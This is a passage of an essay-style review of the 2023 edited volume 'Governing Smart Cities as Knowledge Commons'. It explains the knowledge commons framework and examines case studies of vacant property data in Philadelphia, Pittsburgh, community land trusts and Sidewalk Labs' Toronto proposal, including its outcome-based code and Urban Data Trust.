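# Governing Smart Cities as Knowledge Commons (2023), edited by Brett Frischmann, Michael Madison and Madelyn Sanfilippo

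## The book's question and its framework

A smart city uses networked sensors, pooled data and algorithms in its services and administration. *Governing Smart Cities as Knowledge Commons* collects studies of who decides how such systems work and what happens to the data. Cambridge University Press published it in 2023, and it is free to read online. Its editors are Brett Frischmann, a professor of law, business and economics at Villanova University; Michael Madison, a law professor at the University of Pittsburgh; and Madelyn Sanfilippo, who teaches information science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The book belongs to a series that the three edit with Katherine Strandburg. Other volumes apply the same method to medicine, privacy and markets.

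The book has ten numbered chapters between an introduction and a conclusion. Chapter 1 sets out the research framework. Part I, on the social dilemmas around urban data, covers privacy rules in Seattle and an open data portal in Bloomington, Indiana. Part II, on cities where many agencies decide separately, covers Philadelphia, Pittsburgh, and community land trusts (organisations that hold land on behalf of local people) in Washington, Boston and San Francisco. Part III, on private companies, has one chapter on Walt Disney World and two on Sidewalk Toronto, a project of Google's parent company Alphabet. In Part IV the editors offer cities a list of questions in place of design principles. Editors wrote or co-wrote three of the eight case chapters (Philadelphia, Pittsburgh and Disney World), so the framework's creators did much of the testing themselves.

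### The thesis

The editors argue that the data that make up a smart city need governance, above all where somebody uses the data to control what people do. Governance here includes law, custom, and whatever the design of a device allows or prevents. In the *Introduction*, Sanfilippo, Madison and Frischmann advise readers to put "supposedly" in front of the word "smart" and then ask who gets smarter, about whom, and who gains what power.

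The editors draw an analogy with network neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should not favour some traffic over other traffic. A provider that knows what its customers do online can charge one customer more or give another's traffic lower priority, and neutrality rules limit how it may use that knowledge. A city that runs its roads and public services on data gains the same sort of power over its residents. The editors therefore say that "in some very important respects, smart cities should remain dumb".

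In Chapter 1, the editors argue that cities need to govern data even though they already have ways of governing people. People are unpredictable and can object, whereas a digital record of a person stays fixed, and an official can copy, share and analyse it without the person noticing. Public meetings are only a partial remedy, because residents cannot object to a practice they have never heard of. The argument rests on the premise that liberal societies mostly leave things open and do better that way than by optimising. The editors state this as a general truth, with a brief reference to the legal scholar Julie Cohen on the need for room to play, and a handful of case studies cannot settle it.

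In *Data as an economic good, data as a commons, and data governance*, Purtova and van Maanen (2024) review the economics literature and conclude that governance focused on data as an economic good can only yield more data. They add that data governance is often "a red herring" that draws attention away from other digital problems. This criticism applies to open data portals that cities justify by economic growth, and the editors report little direct evidence in their cases on whether open data leads to growth. It applies less well to the book's thesis, because the editors care more about power over residents than about the market value of the data. In chapter 1, they also tell researchers that data will not be the only resource that matters.

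The worry about control comes from Frischmann and Selinger's *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), which uses the term techno-social engineering for the processes by which technologies and social forces together shape how people think, perceive and act. One everyday example is the online contract, whose design makes reading the terms pointless, so people learn to click "I agree" on sight. Each small decision like this can be sensible on its own, but the decisions add up. *Re-Engineering Humanity* compares the result to an overgrazed pasture, where every herder gains by adding a sheep and together they exhaust the grass. In chapter 1 of the smart cities book, the editors cite this earlier work for a more specific worry, that city technology may impose "choice architectures", arrangements that steer people among preset options, and so leave them less room to act in ways they devise themselves.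 They present this as one extreme. At the other, technology frees residents from the frictions of urban life and gives them more autonomy.

### From fisheries to data

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin used the example of a shared pasture to argue that a resource held in common will end in ruin, because each user gets the whole benefit of using more but bears only part of the harm. Elinor Ostrom, who later received the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences, answered him with field studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had kept going, some for centuries, under rules they made themselves. To compare such cases, she and her colleagues built the Institutional Analysis and Development framework, a common set of headings for describing who shares a resource, under what rules and with what result. Her typical case was a common-pool resource, one that is costly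 to fence off and that shrinks with use, such as a fishery, where the fish one boat catches are no longer available to the others.

Data do not run out in that way. Madison (2014), in *Commons at the Intersection of Peer Production, Citizen Science, and Big Data*, explains the difference through Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers sorted telescope images of about 900,000 galaxies by shape. Kevin Schawinski, then a graduate student at Oxford, had tried the job alone and gave up after classifying 50,000 in a week. In the site's first year, roughly 150,000 volunteers submitted more than 50 million classifications. Looking at an image does not use it up, but the catalogue of shapes did not exist until a community made it, whereas Ostrom's fish were already there. So for knowledge the likely dangers are that nobody produces the resource, or that the people who hold pieces of it never combine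 them. Madison also drops the assumption, common in work with Ostrom's framework, that participants are self-interested individuals choosing the best means to a goal. Some take part because of who they are, or because an institution happened to grow up around them.

In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues that copying a dataset takes nothing from anyone, but curating, documenting and hosting it uses up labour that somebody has to supply. The argument draws on one made by Charlotte Hess and Ostrom in 2007.

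City data fit neither pattern neatly. A city with street cameras may have plenty of records about its residents, and the harm may lie in who uses them and for what. The editors leave it to the researcher to identify the social dilemma in each case (a problem in which people acting separately produce a result that is bad for the group), without assuming that it is overuse or anything else.

### How the framework works

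The editors use "knowledge commons" to mean the governed sharing of information, data or knowledge by a community. The term refers to how a resource is governed, not to the type of resource. A knowledge commons is also not the same as open access. A pool of patents shared among a few firms is a knowledge commons, and so is Wikipedia, whose volunteers work under rules. A poem in the public domain is not, because no community manages it.

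Madison, Frischmann and Strandburg published the Governing Knowledge Commons (GKC) framework in 2010. It keeps the outline of Ostrom's scheme, and at its centre is the action arena, a recurring situation in which members of a community interact and make decisions about a shared resource. Three inputs feed the arena:

- the characteristics of the resource, such as whether many people can use it at once and whether it contains personal information;
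- the attributes of the community, meaning who belongs, who stays outside and what roles members hold;
- the rules-in-use, which are the laws, policies and informal norms that actually govern behaviour, whatever the official handbook says.

The outcomes are the patterns that form in what people do in the arena. A researcher then evaluates them by some criteria. The outcomes also alter the inputs. In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sent in so many questions that the organisers added an online forum within a month. Forum members later discovered a new class of object, the "Green Pea" galaxies, and professional astronomers wrote papers about it. These outcomes changed both the community and the knowledge it shared. Such feedback is stronger in a knowledge commons than in a fishery, because the members keep creating the resource as they take part.

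A researcher has to define an arena so that the three inputs stay roughly fixed over several rounds, because otherwise the inputs can't explain the outcomes. "Smart policing in America" would be too broad for anyone to specify the inputs, and one officer's database search would be too narrow to show a pattern.

For use in the field the editors turn the diagram into a table of questions in four groups. A selection, in shortened form:

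| Group | Representative questions |
|---|---|
| Background environment | What is the legal and cultural setting? Is the resource open, copyrighted or patented by default? What social dilemmas does the community face? |
| Attributes | What do members pool, and how do they obtain it? Which of it is personal information? Who are the members, and who sets the goals? |
| Governance | Which action arenas matter? Which laws and informal norms apply? Who decides, and who selected them? Which affected groups have no say? |
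| Patterns and outcomes | Who benefits? What are the costs and risks? Do members, decision-makers and affected outsiders see the outcomes as legitimate? |

Chapter 10 mentions automated road tolls in only one sentence, as an example of agencies that fail to coordinate, but that sentence has enough detail to illustrate the framework. The resource is the stream of toll plaza records, each containing a tag or number plate, a place, a time and an account to bill. A toll operator, a motor vehicle department and a police force can all use the same record without depleting it. The community consists of state and federal transportation departments, motor vehicle departments, various law enforcement agencies, private tollway operators and the E-ZPass Group, the association behind a toll tag that works across many US states. Drivers supply the data and pay the bills, but it is doubtful whether they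 count as members, and the framework's question about affected groups with no say seems especially relevant to them.

For the rules-in-use, a researcher would look at how each body handles billing, fines, storage and passing records on in practice, and would find that the bodies often decide without consulting one another. The outcome is that drivers struggle to understand the policies, or even to work out whom to ask. A plausible guess about the feedback is that a driver who cannot find the right office cannot get a wrong record corrected, so the next agency works from the error.

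Chapter 10 classes the toll system as dysfunctional polycentricity. Polycentricity is government by many partly independent decision-makers, who may or may not coordinate. Cities were normally governed this way long before they had sensors, and it can work well. The toll example is useful because it shows how drivers can end up lost even when nobody is greedy or careless. But the four groups of questions yield only a diagnosis. They give no reason to choose between merging the agencies, signing a data agreement and opening a joint help desk.

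### Two objections

The lack of a verdict is deliberate, but it is also the most obvious objection to the framework. The editors concede in chapter 1 that the framework includes an evaluation step but no standard for evaluation. Ostrom's studies had an implicit standard, which was whether the fish or the forest lasted. Researchers studying knowledge commons have generally asked whether a community met its own goals, and the editors accept that those goals may conflict with everyone else's interests. In Madison's example from 2014, firms that pool patents to build a complex product and then use the pool to collude have succeeded by their own standards. Van Maanen, Ducuing and Fia (2024), in *Data commons*, call the framework "relatively agnostic" about the norms a commons adopts. They contrast it with Indigenous data sovereignty movements, which connect their struggles and use frameworks that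 reach beyond any single community.

The editors reply with their questions about legitimacy, which require a researcher to ask whether members, decision-makers and affected outsiders regard the arrangement as legitimate, and who had no voice in it. In the patent case, the customers would presumably object, and the study would have to record that. This is an improvement over asking only the firms.

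The legitimacy criterion works less well against the danger that Frischmann and Selinger describe. If technology shapes what people want, their approval is partly a product of the system under study, and a researcher who asks them may mistake conditioning for consent. The Disney World chapter raises the problem in a mild form. As Sanfilippo and colleagues summarize it, visitors' trust in Disney makes data practices acceptable there that would not be appropriate in other settings. The framework's questions do not distinguish whether this acceptance reflects legitimacy or habit. The editors allow other criteria, but in practice the researcher has to bring a standard from outside the framework. One advantage is that people who disagree about surveillance can answer the same questions and compare their findings. With so few cases on record, it may be sensible to do that before judging them.

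The editors, Frischmann, Madison and Sanfilippo (2023), raise the second objection themselves in the *Conclusion*. They ask whether all citizens are members of a smart city's community and, if so, "are we really talking about a commons or commons governance?" A commons needs some line between members and others, and if the whole public counts as members, what remains looks like ordinary public administration. The editors also ask whether a technology vendor is a member, and whether its profit then counts as one of the community's goals.

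Questions about community in a city lead Frischmann and colleagues to nested commons and polycentricity. A city holds many communities, some inside others, and each may share and govern something of its own within the larger system. This approach works for a community land trust because its owners can be identified. It works much less well for a camera on a public street. The people in the footage include commuters and tourists, they have no practical way to opt out, and no body smaller than the city represents them. Frischmann and colleagues acknowledge that the public are the subjects of the data in these cases and have little power over its use.

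Part of the trouble is that "community" has more than one meaning. Van Maanen and colleagues distinguish a thin community, a group of individuals solving a joint problem, from a thick one, a group with a shared language, shared beliefs and a long direct relationship. The residents of a large city are hardly a community in the thick sense, and on many questions about data they are not yet one in the thin sense either. Fia and van Maanen (2025) complain in *Through thick and thin* that writers on collective data governance apply the word to people harmed by data, to groups that band together, and to city dwellers in general, and so confuse what is at stake for each. The GKC questions at least require a researcher to identify the community's members.

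The force of the objection depends largely on how strong a claim the editors want to make. Madison wrote of Galaxy Zoo that his hypothesis was not that it "is" a commons, only that the framework helps to explain how and why it works. The 2023 *Introduction* makes the stronger claim that smart cities are knowledge commons. Researchers can usefully ask who shares what with whom even where hardly anyone shares, so the objection does not defeat the weaker claim, but the stronger one needs evidence from each city that residents govern something.

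### Reception and later use

No independent review of the whole volume seems to have appeared. The Living Library, a website that lists new work on governance, has a notice of the book, but its text is the publisher's description. The editors departed from the practice of earlier volumes by proposing no changes to the framework in light of their cases, though they suggested that future studies ask directly where decision-making is nested, competing or coordinated.

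The most ambitious recent borrowing from the GKC work is Garrido-Merchán's June 2026 classification of shared arrangements for artificial intelligence, such as data cooperatives and publicly funded computing centres. Like GKC researchers, Garrido-Merchán asks how a commons draws its boundaries, who contributes, how open it is and what comes of it. But the classification also takes a direction the editors reject. Its grid sets five kinds of resource (data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy) against the eight design principles that Ostrom drew from long-lived natural commons, among them clear boundaries, monitoring and graduated sanctions. Frischmann and colleagues hold that social science does not yet support any such principles for data, and Fia and van Maanen add that Ostrom warned against turning hers into a blueprint. Classifying with the principles does not go as far as prescribing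 them, but the grid can easily make the absence of a principle look like a defect.

The grid supplies a test that the GKC framework lacks. Under Ostrom's third principle, most of the people the rules affect can take part in changing them. Garrido-Merchán considers this the sharpest difference between a commons and a company or a regulator. The toll network would fail that test, and so would any city department that writes its data rules without the residents.

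## Philadelphia: vacant property data spread across many agencies

Brett Frischmann and Marsha Tonkovich wrote the book's chapter on Philadelphia, *Smart Tech Deployment and Governance in Philadelphia* (2023). They studied two action arenas, the city government's overall plans for smart technology and, within them, its management of vacant property. With research assistants, they coded dozens of publications using the framework's categories. They also interviewed twelve professionals directly involved in the city's technology, for an average of 64 minutes, and let them review the draft. They aimed to describe how the city works and did not try to measure what the technology achieved. Because of whom they interviewed, the chapter has far better evidence on how officials see one another than on whether residents consider the arrangement legitimate.

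### From a jobs portal to a roadmap

In 2011 IBM gave Philadelphia one of 24 grants in its Smarter Cities Challenge, and an IBM team spent a few weeks studying how technology might improve literacy and employment there. The team recommended Digital On-Ramps, an online portal and phone app that would train unemployed and underemployed residents for new industries. Mayor Michael Nutter said 500,000 people needed new skills. In a 2012 speech at an IBM summit, he praised the project as if it had already succeeded. According to research by Alan Wiig that Frischmann and Tonkovich cite, it had not yet recruited any participants or found anyone a job.

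A footnote in the chapter describes the project more favorably. More than 500 young people later signed up for a pilot, and everyone Wiig interviewed considered that a major success. But the software worked badly, teachers did not want the extra work, and some participants had no data plan for their phones. Frischmann and Tonkovich allow that the city either bought hype or ran a pilot and learned from it. The sign-ups make the second reading more credible, but they are not evidence that the portal led to jobs.

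Nutter's executive orders were less exciting but lasted longer. An August 2011 order created the Office of Innovation and Technology to manage information systems across departments. An April 2012 order required each department to catalogue its data and created the post of chief data officer to lead the public release of datasets. When the police, the mayor's office and the press office disagreed about publishing crime records, they negotiated until those with concerns backed down, and the city now regularly updates the records online.

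Departments continued to buy their own technology. The police tested Clearview AI without any public oversight. This facial recognition software draws on photographs from social media, security video and other sources. In March 2020 the City Council passed a nonbinding resolution asking police forces to set clear limits on facial recognition and publish their policies. Open data rules were little help because they covered the release of city datasets, not a department's decision to try a product.

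The city's next plan, the SmartCityPHL Roadmap of 2019, grew out of an inquiry about leased towers on city sites. The technology office asked companies for ideas and received more than 200 responses. Ellen Hwang, who later became the first smart city director, worked with her team to sort the responses in a spreadsheet and brought several departments together to discuss them. The roadmap formalizes this process. Officials first state the problem they want to solve, then collect possible solutions from inside and outside government, and then rank them, partly by their effect on the community.

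Departments do not have to follow the procedure, and Frischmann and Tonkovich did not find that doing so had become a widespread norm. A small programme called Pitch and Pilot had supported a handful of experiments, including cheap devices on city vehicles that photographed the road surface to help the streets department find damage sooner. On residents' part in planning, they found "very little to report", which interviewees blamed partly on the pandemic. Their evidence ends in about 2021, so it covers only about the first two years of the roadmap.

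### Forty thousand vacant properties

Philadelphia had about 2.07 million residents in 1950 and 1.58 million in 2019. Factory closures, the growth of suburbs and federal clearance schemes left it with roughly 40,000 vacant lots and buildings. Private owners hold 74 percent of them. Seven city or quasi-public agencies have managed or sold the public ones:

| Agency | Role |
|---|---|
| Philadelphia Housing Development Corporation (PHDC) | Manages the Land Bank, which the council created in 2013 to gather surplus and tax-delinquent land and sell it |
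| Redevelopment Authority | Now part of PHDC |
| Department of Public Property | Held most of the city's vacant land in 2015; PHDC now runs its sales |
| Vacant Property Review Committee | Reviewed sales until the city moved its work to the Land Bank, after accusations of political meddling |
| Philadelphia Industrial Development Corporation | Sells and leases industrial and commercial property |
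| Sheriff | Auctions property after foreclosure or unpaid tax |
| Philadelphia Housing Authority | Owns affordable housing; can sell homes and lots with federal approval |

Other departments need information about the same properties for reasons other than selling them. Firefighters want to know whether anyone may be inside a building before they enter it, and the water department needs to know whether a leaking line serves an empty house. Yet the water, streets and fire departments kept separate databases and had difficulty even referring to the same property. Allison Lassiter, a professor whom Frischmann and Tonkovich interviewed, explained that staff find it a little faster and easier to work alone than to go through a central office. This is a social dilemma in the framework's sense, because each department saves time but the city ends up with mismatched records.

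The technology office responded with DataBridge, a shared warehouse where departments publish data and use data published by others. According to Hank Garie, the city's geographic information officer, it caught on when departments saw that publishing a dataset spared them repeated phone calls asking for it.

The Vacant Properties Indicators Model depends on this kind of pooling. For every property record in the city, it combines data from various administrative and geographic datasets and scores the property for signs of vacancy. To take an invented example, a house with no recorded water use and several unanswered complaints might score higher than a house with only one of those signs. Frischmann and Tonkovich do not list the signals or their weights. The model identifies likely vacancies, which an inspector would still have to confirm. Anyone can download the data or view it on a public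 map, and a second map, Atlas, shows it beside ownership, zoning and inspection records. The fire and water departments use the model regularly, but some other agencies still rely on their own land-tracking systems.

A list of likely vacancies does not determine who gets each lot. The city charter forbids the sale of city land without the council's authority, and by custom the district's council member must also agree, a practice called councilmanic prerogative. One interviewee doubted that the council had ever wanted the Land Bank to succeed, because members wanted to control which property the city sold and who got it. Unlike a dataset, which everyone can use at once, a lot can go to only one party, and a more accurate vacancy score would not settle whether it should become a garden, a neighbour's side yard or a new house. Council members would also lose much more power by giving up their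 veto over land sales than departments lose by publishing data.

The bodies with land to sell were also largely absent from the roadmap. Its working group included the fire department, the water department and the Department of Public Property, but not the Sheriff, the Housing Authority or PHDC. Officials discussed a vacant property project for Pitch and Pilot but did not pursue it.

### How much land the city has sold

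Frischmann and Tonkovich write that smart technology had not yet significantly improved the sale of vacant property. The Philadelphia Coalition for Affordable Communities, an advocacy group, wrote in January 2021 that the city owned more than 5,000 surplus vacant parcels and had disposed of fewer than 700 in five years. PHDC reported 867 disposals in only three fiscal years (241 in 2018, 305 in 2019 and 321 in 2020). Frischmann and Tonkovich give both sets of figures but do not reconcile them.

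A later figure suggests that the two sources counted different properties. *Close to Home* (Fernandez and Hirschberg, 2025), a report by Temple University law students for the gardening group Iglesias Gardens, cites a newspaper count of only 1,017 Land Bank transfers since 2013. If that total included all of PHDC's 867, three years would account for 85 percent of the transfers made in more than a decade. PHDC more likely included sales it handled for other agencies. Either way, its figures show disposals rising from year to year, but they can't show whether the maps contributed to the increase.

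Frischmann and Tonkovich write in their closing pages that community gardens, affordable housing and side lots would have been difficult, "if not impossible", to achieve without the city's technology. A descriptive study cannot support that claim, and cities sold land to gardeners and builders long before they had online maps.

After a decade of open data, Philadelphia still had no agreed count of its vacant lots. Fernandez and Hirschberg found estimates of 11,548, about 27,000, about 40,000 and 42,100. The lowest is based on datasets from the technology office, which also maintains the vacancy model. Some of the difference probably comes from differing definitions.

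### The Land Bank in 2025 and 2026

The Land Bank's worst recent obstacle was a disagreement with the sheriff's office. The Land Bank can normally make a priority bid at a sheriff's auction, which lets it buy tax-delinquent land without outbidding everyone else. It lost that ability after the auctions moved online, because the two agencies had not agreed on matters such as fees and procedure, WHYY reported in *After long hiatus, Philadelphia Land Bank will begin bidding on vacant properties*. About $5 million for buying land sat in escrow until they made a deal in March 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The Land Bank has since bought 35 garden parcels at an August auction, WHYY reported in *Philadelphia Land Bank buys 35 garden lots, advancing land preservation plan*. By March 2026 it had acquired 69 properties with privately held tax liens, according to its *PLB Board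 Approved Meeting Minutes 3.10.2026* (2026).

The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *The Philadelphia Land Bank is a mess* (2024), found that the Land Bank's online land map was difficult to navigate and that its legally required annual reports had been out of date since 2019. In February 2026 the Land Bank began working with consultants on a single system to track applications. Angel Rodriguez, its executive director, told the board that the system would merge several databases but that firewalls and proprietary data would keep some out, according to the Philadelphia Land Bank's *April 14, 2026 Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2026).

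Mayor Cherelle Parker wants the Land Bank to help her produce and preserve 30,000 homes, and she appointed two new members to its board in October 2025, according to a City of Philadelphia announcement that month. The Land Bank's main programme, Turn the Key, helps people with moderate incomes buy new houses on city land. Of the 1,004 homes the Land Bank had approved by April 2026, 369 had sold, 200 were under construction, and more than 400 were still going through planning and permits. These figures count homes, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier figures, which count land disposals.

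At the same April meeting the board heard a dispute over one lot on North 23rd Street. Neighbours said the family next door had looked after it for about 20 years. In 2019 the family sent the Land Bank an expression of interest and received an automatic email promising a reply within 30 days. But the request could not have succeeded, because the district's council member had reserved such land for affordable housing in 2018. Rodriguez acknowledged that the system sent the same confirmation whether or not a request was eligible. The Land Bank scrapped these requests in 2020 and says it wrote to more than 20,000 people, but its website still carried the old policy in 2026. The board approved the sale of the lot to a developer, with the council office's full support.

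Better data would have helped this family a little, though it would not have given them the lot. An accurate form could have shown them in 2019 that the lot was unavailable, and they could have taken the matter to their council member years before a developer applied.

Another difficulty is that lots labelled "vacant" may be in use. In a 2025 survey of two zip codes, Iglesias Gardens found that residents were looking after 275 of 767 vacant lots. The group campaigns for these gardeners, so its count deserves some caution, but the same problem came before the Land Bank's board in November 2025. Residents brought a petition with about 600 signatures to save a garden on two lots in Ogden Street. They had never had a licence for it, and the board approved housing there by ten votes to one, according to the Philadelphia Land Bank's *November 18, 2025 Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2026).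 One member who voted in favour urged the agency to identify informal gardens earlier. A model that detects vacancy from city records is likely to miss uses the city has never recorded.

Rodriguez says the rules for selling land now make the Land Bank more independent of the council. But his staff still choose lots for housing together with council offices, and a resolution for the March 2026 board meeting made changes to a single seven-home project ["subject to approval by resolution of Philadelphia City Council"](Philadelphia Land Bank (2026)).

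The agencies seem to agree more easily when a garden only needs permission to use the land. In April 2026, seven city offices, including the Land Bank, launched Lotscapes to help community groups find vacant lots and get legal access to them, according to the City of Philadelphia's *From vacant to vibrant* (2026).

### Pittsburgh and the community land trusts

Madison found a similar scattering of authority in *The Kind of Solution a Smart City Is* (2023), his chapter on Pittsburgh. He drew on public documents, nineteen interviews and almost 25 years of living and working in the city. He concluded that this scattering, or polycentricity, "may be a problem to be solved" in Pittsburgh, although Ostrom and others had argued that it can serve local communities well.

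Leaders there coordinate fairly well, because universities, foundations and public agencies belong to small professional networks and people move between them. The county, for example, supplies data services to the city police, who had no data analysts before 2014. Residents are much less involved in these arrangements. Some of the failures have simpler causes. The city dropped a plan for smart street lights when officials realised that it would need thousands of miles of new cable.

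The regional data centre, which publishes open data for the city and the county, refused some county datasets because it did not think the county had done enough to conceal people's identities. Madison gives this as an example of an obstacle, but it can also count in favour of divided authority, because a single merged agency might have published the datasets.

The law scholar Daithí Mac Síthigh reviewed the chapter warmly for Jotwell, an online journal in which academics recommend work they like. He praises its attention to the city's foundations and universities and its scepticism about smart city promotion, and he values the history of earlier projects as a guide to present choices. The review supports Madison's view that the smart city is ["evolutionary rather than revolutionary"]

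, as Madison puts it in his abstract, but it does not examine his argument about polycentricity.

Sharing between organisations worked better among community land trusts, which typically lease land to residents who own the houses on it. Natalie Chyi and Dan Wu describe them in *Community Land Trusts as a Knowledge Commons* (2023), using documents and interviews with six people from five organisations. Almost three quarters of American trusts have fewer than two full-time staff, so advice on grants, property tax or repairs saves them work they would struggle to do alone. Many also use HomeKeeper, a record-keeping system that feeds anonymous figures into a national database. In 2016 the federal housing finance regulator, persuaded partly by those figures, included this form of ownership in a rule on lending to underserved buyers.

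Chyi and Wu deliberately chose active, thriving trusts, which makes success look more typical than it may be. They also report that none of 228 current homeowners in HomeKeeper went through foreclosure in the first eleven months of the pandemic, while 7 percent of people in a national survey went through eviction or foreclosure over one summer. The comparison is weak because the survey included renters and a list of current owners may leave out people who had already lost their homes.

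The trusts have little reason not to share. A trust in Boston loses nothing when one in San Francisco copies its lease, and the two are not competing for the same land. Philadelphia's departments similarly had little to lose by publishing data, but the city's gardeners, developers and council members were competing when they wanted the same lot.

In the book's conclusion, Frischmann and colleagues write that technology does not solve coordination problems between agencies and may make them worse. Philadelphia supports the first claim better than the second, because DataBridge reduced duplicated work, and the delays in selling land came from the charter, the council and the sheriff's auctions. The editors suggest that merging agencies, or putting one department in charge of smart technology, may be one solution. Philadelphia has already moved much of its land business into PHDC, but the district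 council member can still decide what happens to an individual lot.

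## Toronto: a company's plan to run a district by sensor and algorithm

Sidewalk Labs, a subsidiary of Alphabet, proposed new rules for a whole district on Toronto's waterfront and new bodies to run it, whereas in Philadelphia many agencies share control over land and data. Its partner was Waterfront Toronto, a non-profit corporation that the city, Ontario and Canada set up in 2001 to oversee the redevelopment of the lakefront. They announced the project, Sidewalk Toronto, in October 2017. Sidewalk Labs withdrew in May 2020, before construction began.

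Anna Artyushina followed the project for her doctoral research and analysed it in *Can a Smart City Exist as Commons?* (2023). She observed four public events and three meetings of Waterfront Toronto's digital advisory panel in 2019, and she studied the partners' documents and the press coverage. In 2021 she interviewed seventeen people, including Sidewalk Labs employees, officials who had evaluated the project, privacy lawyers, and citizens who had organised against it. By then they all knew the project's outcome, which may have affected what they remembered.

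The site, called Quayside, covers 12 acres. Sidewalk Labs asked for another 178 acres to extend the project. Artyushina gives the extension as 190 acres, but that figure includes Quayside, according to Waterfront Toronto's *Note to Reader* (2019). Sidewalk Labs wanted to lead development on only 32 of the 190 acres and leave the rest to other developers. It planned to attract $3.9 billion in financing and credit. In exchange, it wanted discounted land, intellectual property rights in the data, and performance payments.

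The partners shared no project documents with the city or the province for the first eight months. In *Urbanism Under Google* (2019), a study of this early phase, Goodman and Powles also found that many of the most important features stayed hidden for 18 months.

### The outcome-based code

Ontario controls buildings mostly in advance. Zoning keeps a chemical plant out of a residential neighbourhood, and the building code requires developers to protect residents' daylight, privacy and quiet. For Quayside, the city's plans also called for 75 percent residential and 25 percent other uses. In its winning bid of 2017, Sidewalk Labs proposed to replace much of this with an "outcome-based code". It would have worked roughly like this:

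1. The code would let most buildings hold homes, shops or industry, and would limit the nuisance and pollution that any of them could cause.
2. Sensors would measure noise, light, pollution and energy use, and would collect information about the people using each space.
3. Software would compare the readings with the limits. People and businesses that complied would earn rewards, and those that did not would pay penalties.
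4. The rules would change as data came in, including data on how the property market was performing. Software would also review applications for permits.

Suppose a furniture maker wants to rent the ground floor of an apartment block. A zoning rule might forbid it. Under the outcome-based code, the workshop could open but would pay a fine when its saws exceeded the noise limit. Karim Khalifa of Sidewalk Labs called this "radical mixed use". He told the design magazine Metropolis that sensors would also monitor structural stress from heavy machinery.

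The idea has some appeal, because zoning may ban a quiet workshop that harms nobody upstairs. Artyushina is more concerned with who would run the system. Someone has to decide where the sensors go, how loud is too loud, and what the penalty for a breach should be. Residents can read and contest a zoning rule because it is a public text, but an automated code turns many of the same choices into software settings. She concludes that the code's real purpose was to let whoever controlled the data act as a regulator. The problem would be worse if that controller were also the developer, as Sidewalk Labs hoped to be at Quayside, because it would then be checking its own buildings.

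The design alone doesn't fully support her conclusion about the company's purpose, because a city could own the sensors and vote on the limits in public. Canadian regulators already judge some buildings by performance, too. In its *Master Innovation and Development Plan* (June 2019), Sidewalk Labs proposed using such a procedure for timber towers of about 30 storeys, although the code then allowed only six. Engineers would submit calculations showing that a tower could withstand fire, wind and earthquakes as well as a conventional building. Regulators use that evidence to approve a design, whereas under the outcome-based code, sensors would have kept measuring the occupants for as long as they used the building.

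### Five new governing bodies

The 2019 plan also contained five new bodies, which Sidewalk Labs presented as ways for the community to help run shared infrastructure. Artyushina found that the documents never explained how residents would get representation in them. Four of the bodies dealt with housing, public space, transport and regulation:

| Body | Proposed work | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Waterfront Housing Trust | Gather public and private money so that 40 percent of homes could cost less than the market price | Jennifer Keesmaat, a former chief planner of Toronto, said many of these homes would still be too expensive for people on Canadian wages |
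| Open Space Alliance | Run streets and parks with the help of apps, volunteers and temporary workers | Artyushina said it would treat public space as a business opportunity |
| Waterfront Transportation Management Association | Manage traffic signals, kerbs, parking and prices together | Councillor Gord Perks said it would distance voters from decisions |
| Public Administrator | Deal with regulators on the project's behalf and help update laws | Ontario's privacy commissioner, Brian Beamish, worried that it would deliver city services without being subject to the same privacy and access-to-information laws |

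Some of the criticism was fairer than the rest. Bianca Wylie, who led the #BlockSidewalk campaign, asked why a corporation should become "a broker between people and their governments". But Waterfront Toronto explained to the public that the Public Administrator would, on paper, have answered directly to government. The transport body was a response to a problem like Philadelphia's, since different Toronto departments oversee parking, traffic lights and transit fares. Perks's objection is harder to answer, because the transport body would have reported to the Public Administrator, which was also unelected.

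### The Urban Data Trust

The fifth body drew the most attention. Canadian privacy law protects information about identifiable people, but not a simple count of people crossing a square, even if someone later uses the count in a way that affects the whole neighbourhood. Sidewalk Labs therefore proposed a new category, "urban data", in *Digital Innovation*, a chapter of its 2019 plan. The category covered data, both personal and non-personal, gathered in places where collectors could hardly get people's consent beforehand.

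Anyone who wanted to collect urban data, including Sidewalk Labs, would first classify it and submit an assessment of its uses and risks. The Urban Data Trust would decide whether the benefits outweighed the risks. If it approved, the collector would register its devices, submit to audits, and normally make the data public once nobody could be identified from it. The trust would sign a contract with each collector and could sue over a breach. The contract might let the trust enter a property and remove the sensors.

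Information that people gave through an app or a website counted as "transaction data" and needed no approval. This exemption looks like a weak point. A pedestrian counter in a square would have to go through all four steps, while a phone app that recorded its user's location there might avoid them if the user had clicked "I agree". The app could easily collect more about each person than the counter.

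The Urban Data Trust was not a legal trust, in which a trustee must manage property in the interests of named beneficiaries or for a set purpose. Earlier versions of the proposal mentioned such duties towards residents, but Sidewalk Labs later wrote that it had not intended a legal trust, because such trusts "are not designed to benefit the general public". This reason is doubtful, since charitable trusts exist to benefit the public. The company suggested a non-profit organisation with a five-member board, which might include a data expert, an academic, and one representative each from the community, the public sector and Canadian business.

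Artyushina argues that the trust had two irreconcilable goals, making money from data and protecting privacy. The plan supports a milder version of this criticism. The trust would have charged fees only to cover its costs, so any profit would have gone to the companies that used the data. But its charter would have required it to promote "data-driven innovations" as well as supervise them, and its income would have come from the companies it supervised, so it would have had a reason to approve their proposals.

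Sidewalk Labs also did not propose to ban the sale of personal data. It promised not to sell any itself, and it wanted other companies to justify such sales and obtain explicit consent. Yet it had defined urban data as data for which consent is difficult to obtain, and it is hard to see how a company could get explicit consent from everyone who walks across a square.

Artyushina, drawing on the privacy lawyer Teresa Scassa, also warns that the new category would have exempted the data from Canada's privacy laws. Sidewalk Labs, however, wrote that privacy commissioners would continue to enforce those laws. "Exempted" seems too strong, because a contract cannot repeal a statute, but a second set of definitions could have left people unsure which rules applied.

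Scassa had already applied the GKC framework to the trust in 2020. According to Richard Whitt's chapter in Frischmann, Madison and Sanfilippo's *Private Influence on Decision-Making* (2023), she considered collective governance a good fit for shared city data. But she objected that a single stakeholder had designed the trust from the top down, though many parties had an interest in the data.

### From habits to neighbourhoods

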